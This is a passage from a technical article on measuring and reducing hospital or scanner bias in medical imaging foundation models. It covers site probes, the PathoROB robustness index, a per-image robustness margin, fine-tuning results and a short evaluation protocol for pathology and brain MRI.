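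Removing the site directions did far more damage when the network had to outline brain structures. Rahbar trained a decoder to draw the outlines from the frozen features of all five stages, then removed the site directions as each scan passed through the network.

| Removed from the features | Dice score on held-out sites |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 |
| Site directions, last stage only | 0.84 |
| Site directions, all five stages | 0.18 |
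| The same number of random directions | 0.83 |

The cerebral cortex still had a Dice score of 0.65, but the score for the putamen, a small structure deep in the brain, fell from 0.89 to 0.03. Rahbar concludes that the directions that encode site also encode anatomy, and the control with random directions supports this. Retraining the decoder might recover part of the loss, because Rahbar trained it before removing any directions, so it received features unlike those it had learned from. The site directions also probably account for much more of the variation between scans than the random ones do, so a stricter control would remove directions that account for the same amount of variation.

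Removing site information was unnecessary here. A decoder trained on unaltered features from only two sites reached 0.84 on the others, even though the site was easy to identify from those features.

### The robustness index in pathology

A site probe measures whether the hospital is readable, but the tissue type may be equally readable. De Jong and colleagues wanted to know which of the two matters more for how similar a model considers two images. For each image they found the 50 others with the closest features and counted how many showed the same cancer type and how many came from the same hospital. Their *robustness index* divides the totals over all images:

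index = (neighbours with the same cancer type)/(neighbours from the same hospital).

A value above 1 means that cancer type influences similarity more than the hospital does. The researchers tested the ten models on 2,000 small images, and only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored lowest, at 0.74, although its developers intended it to improve on Phikon, which scored 0.84.

The researchers also traced wrong answers to the hospital. They classified each image by a vote among its nearest neighbours, then checked which centres the neighbours with the wrong cancer type came from. They used only breast and colon cancer because all five centres had supplied both. If the hospital had no influence, about 20% of these misleading neighbours should have come from the same centre as the image. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. A logistic regression was also more likely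 to misclassify the images that this method got wrong because of their centre, so the problem isn't limited to classifiers that vote among neighbours.

PathoROB, a public benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, uses a revised index. A neighbour that shares both the tissue class and the hospital doesn't show which of them made the images similar, and neither does one that shares nothing. The revised index therefore counts only the informative neighbours:

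index = *SO*/(*SO* + *OS*),

where *SO* is the number with the same class from another hospital and *OS* is the number with another class from the same hospital. It runs from 0 to 1. Suppose 30 of an image's 50 neighbours share both class and hospital, 15 share only the class and 5 share only the hospital. The original index is 45/35, or 1.29, and the revised one is 15/20, or 0.75.

Values from different studies are often not comparable, even with the same formula, because the studies use different numbers of neighbours. De Jong and colleagues used 50, *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) used 25, and PathoROB chooses the number separately for each dataset.

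The benchmark combines about 100,000 small images from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose members helped develop it, reports that none of the 20 models tested was fully robust. Classifiers trained on the models' features identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. The most robust models were larger ones trained on more varied data and those trained on text as well as images.

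BIFOLD also describes a classifier that, with high confidence, classified a clearly malignant image as normal because it had learned to associate the image's hospital with healthy tissue. Corrections applied after pretraining, without changing the foundation model, substantially reduced the risk of such errors but didn't eliminate it.

### A margin for every image

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models*, object that the index ignores many images. Their main test used 20,400 images of lymph node tissue from two Dutch hospitals, with equal numbers of tumour and normal images from each. PathoROB's procedure selects 11 neighbours for each image in this dataset. Most of these share the image's class and hospital, so the index doesn't count them. The nearest neighbour that would count was typically about the 149th closest, and only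 10% to 46% of images contributed to the index, depending on the model. Two models' scores could therefore be based on different sets of images.

Their alternative searches as far as necessary. For each image it finds the five nearest images of the same class from another hospital and the five nearest of another class from the same hospital. With *d*class and *d*hospital as the average distances to these two groups,

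margin = (*d*hospital − *d*class)/(*d*hospital + *d*class).

If same-class images are an average of 0.2 apart and same-hospital images 0.3 apart, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A positive margin means that class influences similarity more than hospital does, and a negative one means the opposite.

The median margin ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 across 20 models and was positive for 13 of them. Virchow2 and CONCH tied for the highest median, but the margin was zero or below for 12.9% of images with Virchow2 and 22.5% with CONCH. For every model, the worst tenth of images had a negative average margin. A developer could inspect those images to see whether they come mostly from one hospital or one kind of tumour, although the researchers haven't yet tested this.

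The margin adds little for ranking models. On these images, its rank correlation was 0.95 with the PathoROB index (1 would mean an identical order) and −0.94 with the accuracy of a simple hospital probe, so models whose features revealed the hospital more easily tended to have lower margins. The probe is a reasonable substitute here because the dataset is balanced, which makes chance accuracy the right target.

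Overlap between pretraining and test data makes the rankings harder to interpret. Midnight-12k came seventh on the lymph node images but first on images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the only source of its pretraining data. It also came first on a third dataset, of oesophagus images, so the overlap doesn't explain its whole lead.

### Readable information and used information

A probe can identify the site perfectly from features even when the diagnostic classifier doesn't use the site information in them. Suppose one feature encodes a sign of pneumonia and another encodes only which scanner was used. A classifier that gives the scanner feature a weight of zero makes the same predictions whatever the scanner, but a site probe trained on both features would still score 1.

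There is some evidence of this in pathology. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) tested seven models on prostate tissue from nine slides, each from a different patient. All the slides came from one hospital, so the experiment tested whether features reveal the slide rather than the site, but the same logic applies. The slide was easiest to identify from the features of HistoEncoder, a model pretrained on prostate tissue (90.3% accuracy, compared with 11.1% by guessing). HistoEncoder was also the most accurate at grading tissue from slides left out of training, at 59.7%. Virchow2's features revealed the slide less easily (81.0%), but its grading accuracy on unseen slides was only 47.2%. With nine slides, the ranking of the models could easily change, but the result shows that the model whose features most easily reveal the slide is not necessarily the worst at grading new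 slides.

Low decodability can also mean that a model has extracted too little information of any kind. If a model gave every image the same features, they would contain no information about the hospital or the diagnosis. Grisi and colleagues included a model pretrained on everyday photographs for comparison. On the oesophagus images, its features were less predictive of the hospital than those of all 20 pathology models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.492. It was also the worst at recognising the type of tissue.

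Even features that don't reveal the training hospital and still retain information about disease may fail at a new hospital with an unfamiliar scanner, different patients or another labelling standard. A site probe on the training hospitals can't detect these differences. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, found fewer signs of dataset-specific information after training a small adapter. They are appropriately cautious, claiming only that the features may be more robust across domains.

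To find out whether a particular classifier uses the site, researchers can examine its output instead of its features. They can take healthy patients of similar age from hospitals A and B and calculate how often a random patient from A gets a higher score than a random patient from B, then do the same for patients with the disease. A result near 0.5 means the hospital doesn't shift the scores in that comparison. A result far from 0.5 suggests that the site affects the diagnosis, unless the patients at the two hospitals differ in some unrecorded way. Changing the link between hospital and disease in the training data, as Zech and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence.

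### How well the scores predict results elsewhere

PathoROB tests how easily classifiers built on a foundation model's features learn to use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. It trains linear classifiers on the frozen features many times, strengthening the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data from none to complete while keeping the number of images from each hospital and of each class the same. It then tests the classifiers on balanced images. A model whose features make the shortcut easy to learn should lose more accuracy as the link strengthens.

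Grisi and colleagues repeated the test with 20 models and measured the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance. In a yes-or-no task, a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 removes all of that accuracy, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.79 removes about a third. The next table gives the rank correlations between the models' robustness scores and how well they kept their accuracy. Higher values mean that the score was a better predictor.

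| Images | Margin, training hospitals | Index, training hospitals | Margin, unseen hospitals | Index, unseen hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Four cancer types | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Oesophagus | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

Both scores are good guides to how easily a classifier will learn a hospital shortcut, but less reliable guides to how well it will perform at unseen hospitals. With only 20 models, several of them closely related, a correlation of 0.64 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. The test also measures how much accuracy a model loses to an artificial shortcut, not the accuracy itself, so a model that starts with poor accuracy at a new hospital and loses little of it would do well on the test.

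A smaller experiment with whole slides shows why a hospital probe alone may not be enough. The researchers tested four slide-level models on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres. The probe could identify the centre almost perfectly from all four models' features, so its results couldn't distinguish between them. But when the researchers introduced the shortcut, two of the models lost about 7% and 8% of their above-chance accuracy at the training hospitals, while the other two lost 19% and 25%.

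These comparisons are between existing models, which differ in size and training data as well as robustness. Retraining the same model to raise its index is a more direct test. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) did this with seven models. The method trains a small adapter on PLISM. Given an image of a piece of tissue, the adapter learns to pick out, from 900 candidates, the image of the same spot under another stain or scanner. All the candidates share one stain and scanner, so recognising either doesn't help.

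The index rose for all seven models, with the largest rise for Phikon-v2, from 0.470 to 0.836. Average AUC over 38 slide-level classification tasks also rose for every model, as did the average accuracy of predicted gene activity. But these gains can be much smaller than the gain in the index. For Phikon-v2, the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose only from 0.375 to 0.391. For several models, calibration got worse, so their predicted probabilities matched the true frequencies less well.

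The study used the PathoROB index to decide when to stop training, so the gains in the index probably overstate the improvement in robustness somewhat. The results on the other tasks are better evidence because they played no part in that choice, but they don't establish that robustness caused the improvement, since the extra training may have improved the features in other ways. Filiot and colleagues, who retrained ten models, also reported improvements in robustness and in overall performance on other tasks.

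### A short protocol

Researchers can combine site probes with tests of the diagnosis in this order:

1. Count ill and healthy patients at each site and on each scanner. If a site has only one kind, leave it out of the comparisons that need both.
2. Freeze the features and choose patients who took no part in training them.
3. Train new linear and nonlinear site probes separately among ill and healthy patients. Repeat over at least 50 divisions, and compare the scores with those for shuffled site names.
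4. Run the same probes on the raw images, an untrained copy of the network, and the network before any attempt to remove the site.
5. Measure how well the features predict the diagnosis before and after removal.
6. Compare the classifier's scores between hospitals among patients with the same diagnosis, and retrain it with stronger and weaker links between hospital and disease.
7. Test the diagnosis at hospitals left out of training. Report the AUC, the detection and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold, and the calibration for each hospital.

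If these results disagree, diagnostic performance at held-out hospitals should determine which model to use. A model that works well at several new hospitals doesn't need more site information removed, even if its features still reveal the site, and the brain outlining experiment shows how much harm removal can do. If a model's features don't reveal the site but the model fails at a new hospital, stronger unlearning is unlikely to help until researchers have checked the labels, the case mix and the new scanner. The site probe is most useful when a model fails at new hospitals and the probe still finds the site among patients with the same diagnosis. A shortcut is then a plausible cause, and step 6 can test for it.
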